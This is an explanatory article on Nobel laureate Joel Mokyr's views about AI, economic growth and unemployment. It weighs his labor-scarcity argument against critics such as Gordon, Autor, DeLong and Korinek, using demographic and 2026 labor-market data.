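# Joel Mokyr on AI, jobs and mass unemployment

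## Who is Joel Mokyr, and how does he think AI will affect growth?

Joel Mokyr (born 1946 in Leiden, the Netherlands) is an economic historian who studies how Europe, and later much of the world, grew rich from the eighteenth century onward. He grew up in Utrecht and Haifa, took his doctorate at Yale in 1974 and joined Northwestern University the same year. He still teaches there, in the economics and history departments, and holds a second post at Tel Aviv University. On 13 October 2025 the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2025) gave him half of that year's Nobel prize in economics "for having identified the prerequisites for sustained growth through technological progress". The other half went to Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt for a mathematical model of growth they published in 1992.

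Since then, interviewers have regularly asked Mokyr what artificial intelligence will do to the economy. He expects AI to help growth continue by speeding up science. He also expects new kinds of work to keep appearing and aging societies to run short of workers before jobs. But he insists that nobody can foresee in detail what a new technology will do.

*Technological unemployment* is lasting joblessness that arises because machines do work that employers used to pay people to do. *Creative destruction*, the subject of Aghion and Howitt's model, is the process in which new products and methods drive out old ones, along with the firms and jobs that depended on them. Some people always lose their jobs in this process, but technological unemployment follows only if they, or the workers who come after them, cannot find other jobs. A *general-purpose technology*, such as steam power or electricity,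 is used across most of the economy and leads to further inventions.

Mokyr's remarks on AI come mainly from these occasions:

- 13 October 2025: a press conference on the Evanston campus, which the university had advertised that day in *Northwestern hosts press conference at 3 p.m. with Nobel laureate Joel Mokyr*.
- October 2025: comments to the Wall Street Journal, which a blog reproduced on 15 October in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Nobel Prize in Economics co-winner Joel Mokyr sees AI innovation as progress*.
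- 15 October 2025: a radio interview, Marketplace's *Nobel laureate Joel Mokyr on innovation, AI, and humans messing things up*.
- 20 November 2025: a newsletter interview, Aventine's *What History Tells Us About the Promise of AI*.
- 6 December 2025: an interview in Stockholm, *Transcript from an interview with Joel Mokyr*.
- 8 December 2025: the Nobel lecture, Mokyr's *The Past and Future of Innovation*.
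- 6 March 2026: an episode of Freakonomics Radio, Dubner's *This Is How Progress Happens*.
- Spring 2026: a profile in Northwestern Magazine, Kulke's *The Optimistic Economist*.
- 10 November 2026: a podcast with the economist Luigi Zingales and the journalist Bethany McLean, Chicago Booth Review's *Capitalisn’t*.

### The knowledge feedback loop

Mokyr bases his expectations of AI on his explanation of modern growth. Most sources of growth weaken as an economy draws on them. A tenth machine adds less to a worker's output than the first did, and Mokyr said in his Nobel lecture that the gains from wider trade and better institutions diminish too. He thinks technology has not weakened this way for 250 years because two kinds of knowledge keep advancing each other. Propositional knowledge is roughly science, or how things work, and prescriptive knowledge is roughly technology, or how to do things.

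His standard example, as he told it to Aventine, is the steam engine. Seventeenth-century scientists worked out the properties of steam, realised that people live at the bottom of an atmosphere, and showed that a vacuum can exist. Evangelista Torricelli discovered atmospheric pressure in 1643, and Otto von Guericke built the first vacuum pump. These discoveries made an engine conceivable. When steam in a cylinder cools, it condenses and leaves a vacuum, and the outside air pressure drives the piston down. Denis Papin had a model by 1707, and Thomas Newcomen's working engine followed a few years later.

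Technology has also advanced science. In the nineteenth century, Sadi Carnot, James Joule and Rudolf Clausius studied steam engines and developed thermodynamics, the science of heat and work. Rudolf Diesel then used thermodynamics to build the diesel engine. Mokyr traces the efficient internal combustion engine, and with it the car, to this exchange between science and technology. Knowing why a device works makes it much easier to improve it and design the next one.

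In the lecture he said that such a loop "possibly diverges", using the mathematical term for a sum that grows without limit. The total stock of useful knowledge approaches a ceiling if each round of discovery adds half as much as the one before, but has no ceiling if each round adds at least as much as the last. Mokyr believes the second case describes the world since the Industrial Revolution, though he hedged with "possibly", and the loop itself doesn't guarantee it.

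The loop also doesn't start by itself. In Conversations with Tyler's *Joel Mokyr on Clans, Corporations, and a Culture of Growth* (2026), Tyler Cowen asked Mokyr why Rome had no industrial revolution. Mokyr pointed out that the Romans never made spectacles, even though they had glass and readers whose eyes failed with age. Their scholars despised manual labor, and the people who studied nature never talked to the people who made things. Growth therefore has three prerequisites, which Kulke sets out in her profile: useful knowledge, workers skilled enough to turn ideas into machines, and institutions that reward invention rather than punish it as heresy, as earlier societies did.

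### AI as a research instrument

AI enters this loop on the technology side, as a tool for scientists. Mokyr argues that new instruments have often set off waves of scientific discovery. Galileo used a telescope to find moons of Jupiter that are invisible to the naked eye. In 1830 Joseph Jackson Lister published a lens design that removed the blurring and false colors of early microscopes, and biologists could then see bacteria clearly. X-ray crystallography, which reveals how atoms are arranged in a crystal, has led to more than twenty Nobel prizes and helped uncover the structure of DNA. In the Stockholm interview, Mokyr described AI as another such instrument, after the telescope, the microscope and the fast computer, and predicted that it would transform physics, chemistry, biology and economics.

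One slide in the lecture is headed "Is AI the mother of all GPT's?", where GPT stands for general-purpose technology. Mokyr answered that whatever else AI does, it is "a fabulous RA", or research assistant, and he illustrated this with a paragraph praising AI assistants that ChatGPT had written in under twenty seconds. The uses he listed range from interpreting medical scans to identifying 2.2 million new crystal structures with GNoME, a Google DeepMind system. On *Capitalisn't*, McLean objected that AI might mostly regurgitate what people already know. Mokyr replied that much innovation consists of recombining existing ideas, which requires knowing what those ideas are. By that reasoning, a machine that only made existing knowledge easier to reach would still speed up invention.

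Mokyr has given different accounts of how big a change AI will bring. In remarks to the Wall Street Journal, reproduced by ChatGPT Is Eating the World, he likened AI to the computer of the 1950s and called it "a very convenient tool". Later, in March 2026, he told Dubner that it might be one of the greatest revolutions in the speed of science since the printing press.

The results of 2026 bear out the larger estimate. In October OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, as OpenAI reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026). The proof also settles the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension; mathematicians had proved the three-dimensional case only in 2025. These results also make AI harder to compare to a telescope. Galileo had to work out for himself that the specks he saw beside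 Jupiter were moons, but OpenAI's models worked out the proof themselves, so "research assistant" understates their role.

Mokyr told Kulke that AI "cannot replace human intelligence", but his examples were a symphony composed under the weight of unrequited love and a novel about living under foreign rule. These concern feelings and motives, and don't address how much of the research AI will end up doing.

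The framework of Mokyr's fellow laureate, Philippe Aghion, leaves more room for AI to generate ideas itself. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, which Aghion wrote with Jones and Jones, treats AI partly as the latest stage in two centuries of automating production, and partly as something that may change how people create ideas. Mokyr's case for growth rests almost wholly on the second effect. If machines can generate ideas as well as help people look for them, discovery could speed up more than if AI were only a research tool, because the supply of human researchers would no longer limit it.

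That concerns the scientific half of the loop. Turning knowledge into something people can use still takes time. Insilico Medicine reported in *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* (September 2026) that it had begun a late-stage trial of rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring it found with the help of AI. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if the trial goes well.

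### The dispute with Robert Gordon

Robert Gordon, an economist and Mokyr's colleague at Northwestern, doubts that the loop still works as it did. The two have argued about it in public since at least 2013 or so, when Zingales watched them debate at a conference in New York. Gordon thinks inventors have already made most of the easy advances. Electric light, running water and the motor car changed daily life in ways that can happen only once. He expects later inventions to matter less and cost more, and he expects what he calls headwinds, including public debt and an aging population, to slow growth.

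There are good arguments for this view. City Journal's *Bubbles and Innovation* starts from the fact that advanced economies have grown more slowly since the 1970s than in the first two-thirds of the twentieth century. This slower growth came while computers spread into every office. The Oxford economist Carl Benedikt Frey focused on the persistent productivity slowdown in another episode of Chicago Booth Review's *Capitalisn't*. In November 2026, he extended the doubt to AI, telling Partridge (2026) in *Carl Benedikt Frey* that new technology does not necessarily raise productivity.

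Mokyr included some of the strongest evidence for Gordon's side in his own Nobel lecture. Jack Scannell and colleagues found in 2012 that the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research spending had halved about every nine years since 1950, a fall of around eightyfold after adjusting for inflation. This trend is called Eroom's law, which is "Moore" spelled backwards, after Moore's law (the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip). In drug research, each round of the feedback loop was costing far more than the one before.

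Mokyr has several replies to this. The best known is that science builds ladders, so as the scientific base of technology grows, people can reach fruit that was once too high. The best fruit may be near the top, and the tree is still growing. He adds that old firms may well run into diminishing returns, but young and hungry ones replace them. On *Capitalisn't*, he said there is no historical evidence that people ever run out of ideas.

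Mokyr's ladder metaphor does not fully answer the point about cost. Gordon can accept that valuable ideas remain and still point out that each one takes more researchers and more money to find. The fact that ideas have never run out does not show that they stay affordable. AI could matter most to the argument by making research much cheaper. If it does, the decline that Scannell and his colleagues found should slow or reverse, and Mokyr would have an answer to Gordon on cost. The number of drugs approved per billion dollars of research spending could show such a change, though not for some years. A count of new crystal structures could not, since most of them may never become useful materials.

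Mokyr also disputes the growth figures themselves. He told Aventine that statisticians designed national income accounts for an economy that made wheat and steel, and that those accounts miss most of the value of things like GPS or WhatsApp, which cost users little or nothing. Fortune (2025) recalled that he made the same complaint to the Associated Press in 2015 about the music service Spotify, which had replaced a collection of more than a thousand CDs for a small monthly fee. The complaint is fair, but it explains a slowdown only if the accounts miss more now than they used to, and one of his own examples is evidence against that. He pointed out to Dubner that anesthesia spared people unimaginable pain from the mid-nineteenth century on, yet barely affected GDP. If the figures left out anesthesia then and leave out free maps now, growth may have been higher than recorded in both periods,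 and the slowdown between them could still be real.

Mokyr and Gordon are closer on the headwinds than their reputations suggest, since Mokyr ranks the dangers differently but does not dismiss them. He closed his lecture by quoting Schiller and saying that the most serious headwind is human stupidity, not debt or aging. Yet in November he had told Aventine that he was "really worried" about both debt and aging, and had spoken of a debt crisis that would crush society.

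### How much growth he expects

Mokyr's forecast for AI is modest. Aventine asked him whether he expected radical abundance or a small rise in growth, and how long it would take. He gave no figure or date. He said that humanity faces climate change, mounting government debt and a demographic squeeze, and that he hopes AI can be used against the worst of these because a general-purpose technology has so many uses. "It's not going to create abundance," he said, but he would be "quite happy with it" if it kept society from deteriorating.

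That claim is about what would happen without AI. If living standards would otherwise decline, AI could do an enormous amount of good and still leave them roughly flat. In Stockholm he said that with AI "we have a chance" against climate change, but added that he was not predicting success. He sounded more optimistic at the Nobel banquet two days after his lecture, when he said "You ain't seen nothin' yet!", but he was talking about technology. His doubts are about whether institutions can keep up with it.

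Mokyr's most concrete examples of gains from AI are in services. Lecturers teach to the middle of the class, which bores the students at the top and bottom, and doctors prescribe what works for seventy percent of patients and wait to see whether it helps. AI could tailor lessons to each student and drugs to each patient, which he told Aventine would change human life enormously. By his own account of GDP, a good part of this improvement might never appear in the growth figures, so it is hard to confirm or refute his optimism with them.

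Mokyr is also worried by the sums being invested in AI. "I think it is something of a speculative bubble," he said on *Capitalisn't* in November 2026, although he added that a bubble of this kind is "not abnormal". That same week, Jared Bernstein, a former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, told Krugman (2026), in *bubbel trubbel*, that AI was probably a bubble and also likely to raise productivity significantly. Krugman was unsure whether it was a bubble. Both of Bernstein's claims can be true, because a bubble means that investors have paid too much, and a useful technology can outlast their losses. British railway shareholders lost heavily in the late 1840s, but the country kept the railways. According to the podcast's summary, Mokyr expects some sort of reckoning for AI. He would still press on faster, because climate change and the aging of the population will continue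 while the markets recover.

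## Why does Mokyr expect a shortage of workers and not of jobs?

Mokyr's main reason for not fearing mass unemployment is demographic. On the day he won the Nobel prize, he said at a press conference in Evanston that the main concern about the labor market is "not technological unemployment. It's labor scarcity." The Daily Economy's *Are the Benefits of AI Worth the Risk of ‘White-Collar Bloodbath’?* quoted the remark a month later, and Northwestern University's *Northwestern’s Nobel Laureate* links to the recording. *Labor scarcity*, which Mokyr also calls a manpower shortage, means that fewer people are able and willing to work than employers need.

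Mokyr gave his reasons to Aventine about three weeks after the prize. Asked whether AI would destroy jobs without creating new ones, he answered that the world is running short of people. He added, as a "footnote", that new kinds of jobs keep appearing. The two arguments are independent, because if workers are scarce, someone who loses a job to a machine can take one that already exists. The scarcity argument is also easier to check, because demographers can count much of the future workforce today.

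### Aging, working hours and women's employment

Mokyr blames the shortage partly on aging. Everyone born in the United States who will be 25 or older in 2050 is already alive, as Conversable Economist's *Some Snapshots of the US Demographic Future* (2026) points out, so only immigration, death rates and people's willingness to work can still significantly change the balance between workers and retirees. According to the Congressional Budget Office's *The Demographic Outlook* (2026), there are 2.7 Americans aged 25 to 64 for each person aged 65 or older in 2026, and there will be 2.2 in 2056. The office expects 1.58 births per woman in 2026, well under the 2.1 needed to keep the population steady without immigration.

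The same projections show that the number of Americans aged 25 to 54 will keep growing until 2042. So for the next fifteen years or so, there will be fewer American workers per retired person, but the total number of workers will not fall. The projections depend heavily on immigration. The office estimates that net immigration fell to 410,000 people in 2025, and it assumes an average of 1.2 million a year from 2037 on. Without any immigration, the population would start to shrink in 2030.

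Other countries are aging faster. Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who shared the 2024 Nobel prize, reports in *The Silver Linings Of an Aging World* (2026) that about two-thirds of humanity lives where fertility is too low for each generation to replace itself. Italy has 39 older people for every 100 people aged 15 to 64, and will have 50 by 2035.

Mokyr also expects a shortage of workers because people work fewer hours over a lifetime. They retire, work shorter weeks and take longer vacations, and he says the total has "fallen enormously in the last 100 years". He is right over that period. A full-time worker in the late nineteenth century worked about 3,000 hours a year, while employed Americans now average about 1,800 and Germans about 1,350. Some of the difference comes from part-time work, which adds to the supply of labor when the person would otherwise have had no job.

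But people have recently been retiring later, at least in the United States. Nearly a fifth of Americans over 64 are now in the labor force, compared with about a ninth in the mid-1980s. Mokyr, who is one of them, told Conversations with Tyler a few months before turning 80 that he refuses to retire. Longer lives partly offset the effect of later retirement. The Congressional Budget Office expects a 65-year-old to live another 21.9 years in 2056, up from 19.8 today, so people who retire at the same age as now will spend about two more years in retirement.

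Working hours are partly a choice, which makes them a weaker cause of lasting scarcity than aging. Employers who cannot find staff can pay people more to work longer or retire later. The economist Dean Baker stresses in *Big insight for the AI will take all the jobs gang* (2026) that hours are not fixed. Hours can also fall if machines take over work. An economist interviewed in Fortune's *You're looking at the AI revolution all wrong* (2026) equated 40 percent unemployment with a three-day week. Total work is the same whether 60 percent of people work five days or everyone works three, but in the first case 40 percent of people have no wage. Mokyr mentions shorter hours only as a cause of scarcity, though they could also spread the remaining work if AI made labor plentiful.

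His last cause is that women's employment has stopped rising. For 30 or 40 years, he told Aventine, the growing share of women in paid work made up for the other losses, but "we've exhausted that". In the United States the rise ended about a quarter of a century ago, earlier than he implies. About 34 percent of American women were in the labor force in 1950 and 60 percent in 1999, and the share has not gone higher since. The rate for all adults fell from 67.1 percent in February 2001 to 61.9 percent in March 2026, according to RealClearMarkets, and much of that fall reflects aging.

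Some of the countries with the worst demographic problem still have, or recently had, the reserve of workers that Mokyr considers exhausted. In Italy, about 57 percent of women aged 20 to 64 had a job in 2024, compared with about 71 percent across the European Union. Closing that gap would increase the number of Italians at work by roughly a tenth. Japan, which has one of the world's oldest populations, raised the employment rate of women aged 15 to 64 from about 61 percent in 2012 to over 70 percent in 2019.

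### How much pressure aging creates

The American figures give a sense of scale. Suppose that nobody over 64 works, and that people aged 25 to 64 work as much as they do now. Today there are 2.7 potential workers for each older person, and in 2056 there will be 2.2. Dividing 2.7 by 2.2 gives about 1.23, so each worker would have to produce 23 percent more for the economy to produce as much per older person as it does today. Over thirty years that is 0.7 percent a year. (The budget office's previous projection, a fall from 2.8 to 2.2 by 2055, gives 27 percent, or 0.8 percent a year.)

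That calculation overstates the burden, because older people do not consume everything the economy makes. People aged 25 to 64 will fall from 73 percent of Americans aged 25 and over to 69 percent by 2056. To keep output per adult steady, each worker would have to produce 6 percent more by then, or 0.2 percent more a year. American output per hour has grown by about 2 percent a year since the Second World War. At anything near that rate, Americans could still grow richer on average as the population ages.

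The pressure is heavier in the next decade. The older population will grow by 1.6 percent a year until 2036, while the group aged 25 to 54 grows by 0.5 percent and the group aged 55 to 64 shrinks. The same arithmetic, applied to Acemoglu's figures for 2035, gives these results:

| Country | Older people per 100 aged 15 to 64, now | By 2035 | Extra output per worker to keep output per older person steady | Extra output per worker to keep output per person over 14 steady |
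|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 29 | 34 | 18% | 4% |
| Italy | 39 | 50 | 28% | 8% |
| China | 21 | 34 | 62% | 11% |

China's 11 percent amounts to a little over 1 percent a year, which is modest for an economy that has grown so fast. Italy's 8 percent may be harder to achieve, because Italian output per worker has hardly grown since 2000. Aging therefore holds back living standards, but in most places only moderately.

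Mokyr has studied a similar drag in Britain during the Industrial Revolution. He told Cowen that high birth rates left workers with many children to feed, which held back living standards until the middle of the nineteenth century. Those children later joined the workforce, whereas most retired people will not return to it. Still, the British case shows that workers do not necessarily prosper when each supports many dependents. Mokyr himself says that some groups clearly lost during those decades.

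### Vacant care jobs and displaced office workers

A national shortage of workers does not guarantee a suitable job for everyone who loses one. An aging population increases demand for particular kinds of work, above all care. The Congressional Budget Office expects the number of Americans aged 65 or older to average 75 million over the next thirty years, about twice the average of the past fifty. Many of them will need nurses and home aides. An insurance clerk whose employer replaces her with software can take one of these jobs only if she is willing, has the training and lives close enough. A construction job would probably suit her even less.

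Mokyr accepts that technological change always hurts some people, because their skills are no longer needed or their location has lost its value (Mokyr and Schrager 2022, in *The Future Economy*). He adds that "the alternative is worse," meaning a society that does not change. That may justify the change, but it does not help these people find work.

In *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class* (2024), the labor economist David Autor compares air traffic controllers with crossing guards. Both prevent collisions, but in 2022 the median controller earned $132,250 and the median guard $33,380. Most controllers could fill in as crossing guards, while a guard would need years of training to replace a controller. So displaced professionals can usually find some job, but it may pay a quarter of what they earned before.

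Autor argues that computers have already had this effect on less educated workers. People who would once have become typists or factory workers went into cleaning, food service and personal care, and their numbers held down wages that were already low. They did not become permanently unemployed. Mokyr could likewise be right about unemployment even if many people end up in worse jobs.

The speed of change also matters. Autor studied the "China shock", the surge of Chinese imports that closed many American factories. He told the political scientist Yascha Mounk that he had learned from this research how scarring rapid change can be when people lose career jobs. Demand for care will grow over decades, but an employer can install new software within months.

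Labor scarcity does help workers at the bottom. In the same conversation, Mounk pointed to Autor's finding that less affluent American workers have done comparatively better than affluent ones since the pandemic. One would expect this when employers compete for staff. Continued scarcity could also raise pay for care work. Displaced office workers would still have to move into it, but the move would be less painful.

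### AI as a cure for the shortage

A deeper problem is that AI relieves a labor shortage by doing work that people would otherwise have done. Without new demand for labor, workers stay scarce only if AI replaces less labor than aging removes. The calculation above suggests that aging removes only about 6 percent of American labor, relative to the adult population, over thirty years.

In 2025, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, described a possible future in which 20 percent of people have no job within one to five years, according to The Daily Economy. A rise from 4.3 percent, the American unemployment rate in late 2025, to 20 percent would put about another 16 percent of the workforce out of work. That is well over twice what aging removes in three decades. In July 2026, the economist Jed Kolko said in EconoFact's *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (2026) that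 AI's effects were not yet visible in some of the broad labor market data. But if automation did move as fast as in Amodei's scenario, aging would shrink the workforce far too slowly to offset the lost jobs.

In *It’s Running Out of Workers Day at the Washington Post!*, Baker (2026) mocks newspaper commentators who warn both that AI will take all the jobs and that we are running out of workers, since a world without jobs would have no use for more workers. He sees little evidence for either fear. According to the studies he trusts, AI will raise productivity by less than the technology boom of 1995 to 2005 did. If they are right, AI would not overwhelm the demand for labor, and Mokyr's conclusion would probably hold, though for reasons that have little to do with aging.

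Mokyr avoids this contradiction because he fears only the shortage. But his argument for it is about the supply of workers, and he leaves demand largely to the footnote. Autor's 2024 essay has the same gap. He wrote that rich countries, including the United States, "will run out of workers before we run out of jobs" unless immigration policy changes drastically, and called this "a demographic fact". Birth records show how many people can turn 30 in 2053, but not how many workers employers will want that year. AEI's *The Jobless AI Future Is Still a Long Way Off* also warns of "not too many workers, but too few", but it does argue the demand side: higher incomes lead people to buy more, and employers then need more workers.

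Autor also suggests a way to address the mismatch problem, which Mokyr did not do in his remarks to Aventine. He thinks AI could guide people with some training through decisions now reserved for doctors, lawyers and other experts, which would open better-paid work to more of them. He called this "not a forecast but a claim about what is attainable".

A shortage of workers can also speed up automation. Smith (2026), in *Labor shortages and industrial advancement*, describes how a wartime labor shortage during the Industrial Revolution pushed English farmers to adopt labor-saving technology. Mokyr doubts the broader theory that Britain became inventive because its labor was expensive. He told Cowen that British wages were high because British workers were more productive. His objection is about why machines get invented, and employers who cannot hire may still buy them. If employers in aging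 countries turn to AI because they cannot find workers, the shortage could ease much sooner than population projections alone would suggest.

### Aging as a threat and as a reassurance

Mokyr told Aventine how much aging worried him, but a month later, in his Nobel lecture, he ranked it below human stupidity as a threat to growth. In the spring of 2026, Kulke listed an aging population and a declining workforce among the "unprecedented existential threats" that Mokyr believes technology must solve.

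These statements are compatible if he means that aging is a grave problem with a technical solution that foolish politics could block. In his banquet speech he said the only way forward was "to adapt and invent ourselves around these problems". Acemoglu similarly wants aging societies to invest in technology and adapt their institutions to longer lives.

But this makes aging a reason to want AI to replace labor, while Mokyr's answer about jobs uses aging as a reason not to worry if it does. The two arguments are compatible only up to a point, because AI has to do much of the missing workers' work to rescue an aging society, and the more of it AI does, the less their absence protects everyone else's jobs. The population figures give no reason to expect automation to stop once it has filled the gap. If it goes further, Mokyr's confidence about jobs has to depend on the new work he mentioned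 only as a footnote.

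## Will new kinds of work replace the jobs that AI takes over?

Mokyr told Aventine that by 2100 there will be jobs we cannot imagine now. If someone had told his grandmother in 1910 that some of her great-grandchildren would be video game designers or cybersecurity experts, he said, she would have had no idea what they meant.

This is a good answer to anyone who concludes that no new jobs will come because they cannot think of any. It leaves open whether there will be enough new jobs and whether employers will want people to do them. Asked whether this time would be different, Mokyr said "basically: No" and referred to an article he had published a decade earlier. That article, *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth* (Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth, 2015), gives the reasoning and history behind his answer.

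### How machines create work

When a machine makes a product cheaper, its buyers have money left for other things. If the price of clothes halves, a household that spent $100 a month on them can buy the same clothes for $50. It might spend the other $50 in restaurants, which then hire cooks and waiters. Sometimes people buy so much more of the cheaper product that its makers also need more staff. Ip (2026) points out in *Tech Has Never Caused a Job Apocalypse. Don’t Bet on It Now* that technology also makes some of the remaining workers more productive and better paid, and leads to new businesses.

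New machines also create supporting jobs. Nineteenth-century factory owners hired mechanics to repair the machines, supervisors to oversee the workers, and accountants to manage firms of unprecedented size. But Mokyr and his co-authors put more emphasis on entirely new products. In a summary for an LSE blog, they argued that people who predict mass unemployment often consider only new ways of making existing goods and overlook the invention of new goods, which creates other jobs.

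Computers gave rise to whole new occupations, which today employ over six million people in the United States, according to The Economist's *The jobs apocalypse is postponed. An AI jobs boom is here* (September 2026). Another eight million work in new industries such as e-commerce and content creation. Together, these workers make up roughly one in twelve employed Americans.

None of this guarantees work for people, though. If the restaurants in the example used robots to cook and serve, most of the household's spare $50 would go to whoever owned or built the robots.

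### What happened in the Industrial Revolution

The 2015 paper covers three old fears about technology. One is that machines will take people's jobs. Another is that technology degrades work or leaves people without the sense of purpose that work gives them. The third, the opposite of the first, is that technological progress is running out, as Gordon argues.

Mokyr and his co-authors found that the Industrial Revolution did not cause large-scale unemployment. Even the Luddites, the English workers who broke machines between 1811 and 1816, had mixed motives. In Nottingham they were more concerned about low wages and working practices than about mechanization. Working-class leaders complained about long hours in the mills, which would be unlikely if work were generally scarce.

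Some workers did lose their living. Spinning machines displaced people who spun yarn at home, but many of them could take up weaving, because cheap yarn had made cloth a booming trade. The power loom came about a generation later. It could do the work of ten to twenty hand weavers and created few factory jobs. According to Knowable Magazine's *What happens to the weavers?*, the average pay of hand weavers in the English cotton industry fell from 240 pence a week in 1806 to less than 100 by 1820, before adjusting for prices. David Ricardo, the leading economist of the day, told Parliament in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labor, but he retracted this in a new chapter published two years later.

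Mokyr and colleagues describe the weavers' decline as largely "a one-generation affair". The weavers' children could become engineers or telegraph operators, but that did little to help a weaver of forty. For workers in general, by many estimates, pay took longer than an average working lifetime to reflect the gains in productivity. By one estimate the paper cites, British wages rose less than 30 percent between the 1780s and the mid-1850s, or under 0.4 percent a year.

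Mokyr's answer to Aventine, "basically: No", matches the paper's conclusion but leaves out most of its warnings. He and his co-authors found it "frighteningly plausible that this time will be different", with large parts of the labor market dislocated, because future machines might be able to reason, read and sense. They still judged lasting mass unemployment "highly unlikely", but they expected a painful transition for some workers and said it would require public policy. Governments might have to top up the wages of some groups and provide more food, housing, education and health care.

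### The people who lose

In his Nobel banquet speech, Mokyr listed job losses among the downsides of creative destruction, Kulke reports. In the 2022 conversation published as Mokyr and Schrager, he said the alternative was worse and gave the example of Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns. From about 1600 they put stability above everything else, and the economy stagnated for some 250 years. Mokyr told Marketplace in October 2025 that losses are "the price you pay for progress" and that "there's very little you can do" about them. His one recommendation was more flexible training, so that people whose task becomes obsolete can easily switch to another.

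Tokugawa Japan is a good argument against stopping technological change, but not against compensating the people harmed by it. A country can adopt the power loom and also support its weavers, and Mokyr and his co-authors recommended something similar in 2015. Flexible training is a much smaller remedy, and it works only if workers can switch to other decently paid work. Spinners could move into weaving, but weavers had few good options nearby, even with more training, and after 1840 many people in their position emigrated to North America.

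### Can people stay ahead of the machines?

New work can replace the old only if people remain better or cheaper than machines at enough of the new tasks. They did in the nineteenth century. According to the 2015 paper, the Luddites' fears did not come true mainly because the machines "could only replace a limited number of human activities". They replaced strength and dexterity but could not read, compare or make quick decisions.

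The economist Brad DeLong thought the paper failed to deal with what happens when that changes. In his reply, *Technological Progress Anxiety*, published by Equitable Growth in September 2015, he argued that every earlier machine, from the potter's wheel to the assembly line, needed something to control it, and human brains were far better at this than anything else. So machines that made muscles less valuable made brains more valuable, but computers now compete with brains too.

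In DeLong's view, the usual argument that displaced workers will always find something useful to do applies equally well to horses, which are strong, fast and fairly intelligent. Yet the number of horses in America peaked in the 1910s, he believes, and then fell sharply, because most horses' work was no longer worth the cost of their feed and care.

Unlike horses, people can learn a new trade, own property and vote. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a Stanford study of payroll records, says employment and real wages held up in earlier waves of technology because human abilities are general. But AI companies are trying to build machines with the same generality. Property and votes could give people a share of what the machines produce, but not a job.

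Mokyr and his co-authors had a more technical defense, the law of comparative advantage, which holds that even someone who is worse at everything should specialize in whatever they are least bad at. Suppose that in an hour an AI system can write ten reports or settle two customer complaints, while a person can write one report or settle one complaint. The AI gives up five reports for every complaint it settles, but the person gives up only one, so it makes sense for the person to handle complaints.

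The person's pay depends on how scarce the AI is. If computing capacity is limited and each report sells for $10, an hour of the AI's time is worth $100. Settling a complaint with AI then costs $50, and an employer would pay a person up to $50 an hour to do it instead. If capacity becomes so plentiful that an hour costs $1, settling the same complaint with AI costs 50 cents, and an employer would pay a person no more than 50 cents an hour. The person has a comparative advantage in complaints in both cases. This supports the paper's claim that most people will have useful tasks, but the pay may be too low to live on.

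Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, is worried about this second case. He told Knowable Magazine that even where jobs survive, human work could become less valuable and wages could fall. Labor earns a good wage partly because it is scarce, and machines that can do any cognitive task would in effect add a vast number of new workers. Unless governments intervene, Korinek thinks, many workers could be displaced and pay could fall sharply. Mokyr's prediction that there will be no mass unemployment could still come true if people accepted the lower wages.

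Mokyr responds to fears of this sort by saying that AI is a tool. "It's never you. It's always separate from you," he told Kulke. But the power loom was also a tool, and it ruined the hand weavers. Employment depends on how many people an employer still needs once the tool is in use. Mokyr's other claim, that AI "cannot replace human intelligence", rests on human feelings and experience. These are less help to someone who checks invoices, but they may protect jobs in which customers want a person. Korinek mentions psychotherapists, childcare providers and religious counselors, at least in the short term.

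AI research itself shows how quickly machines can take on new work. Looking after the training of large AI models is a job that hardly existed when Mokyr and his co-authors wrote their paper. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, estimates how often the company's AI agents complete research tasks without help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these figures:

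| Type of task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

The agents succeeded at an estimated 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. OpenAI wrote in its September report of the same name that people still set its research priorities and judge which results to pursue. A job consists of many tasks, and when agents do half of them, the other half can become more valuable. Even so, these figures weaken the analogy with 1910. Video game designers had decades of work before any machine could do much of it. If AI learns new tasks within a few years after they appear, inventing more of them will not keep people employed for long.

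### What the labor market shows so far

There is no mass unemployment in the United States. The unemployment rate was 4.0 percent in November 2026, down from 4.5 percent a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). The rate fell only because the labor force shrank by a million, and about 120,000 fewer people had jobs than a year before. But even if all of the million had stayed in the labor force and failed to find work, unemployment would have been about 4.6 percent, still low by historical standards.

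One economist quoted in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) sees this as an economy that has run out of people to hire, much as Mokyr would expect. Pay does not fit that reading well, because hourly wages rose 3 percent over the year while prices rose 3.7 percent. Employers competing for scarce workers usually have to offer larger raises.

The Economist estimated in September that AI had created about one million American jobs, compared with roughly 200,000 lay-offs attributed to AI since mid-2023. It based the estimate on job growth that exceeded wider trends. Five industries involved in building data centers had added about 320,000 more jobs since 2023 than trends in construction and manufacturing would suggest. Employment of engineers, software developers, mathematicians and data scientists had grown by about 730,000 more since 2022 than the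 trend in professional work would suggest. The magazine acknowledged that AI did not create all of these jobs.

The comparison also counts gains more generously than losses. It includes all growth above the trend, but only those lay-offs that someone blamed on AI. That leaves out jobs that disappear when employers don't replace people who leave. Employment in customer service has fallen by about 10 percent since January 2023, when the country had some 2.8 million customer-service representatives. That decline alone comes to around 280,000 jobs, though AI may not have caused all of it. AI may well have created more jobs than it has destroyed so far, but the ratio is probably lower than five to one.

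Many of the new jobs are also old kinds of work, at least in part. Data centers need electricians and cooling specialists, but most of them only during construction. Gad Levanon of the Burning Glass Institute offers a better measure of new work. His preliminary research, cited by The Economist, uses career histories to estimate that about one percent of American professional jobs, or around a million, would not exist without AI.

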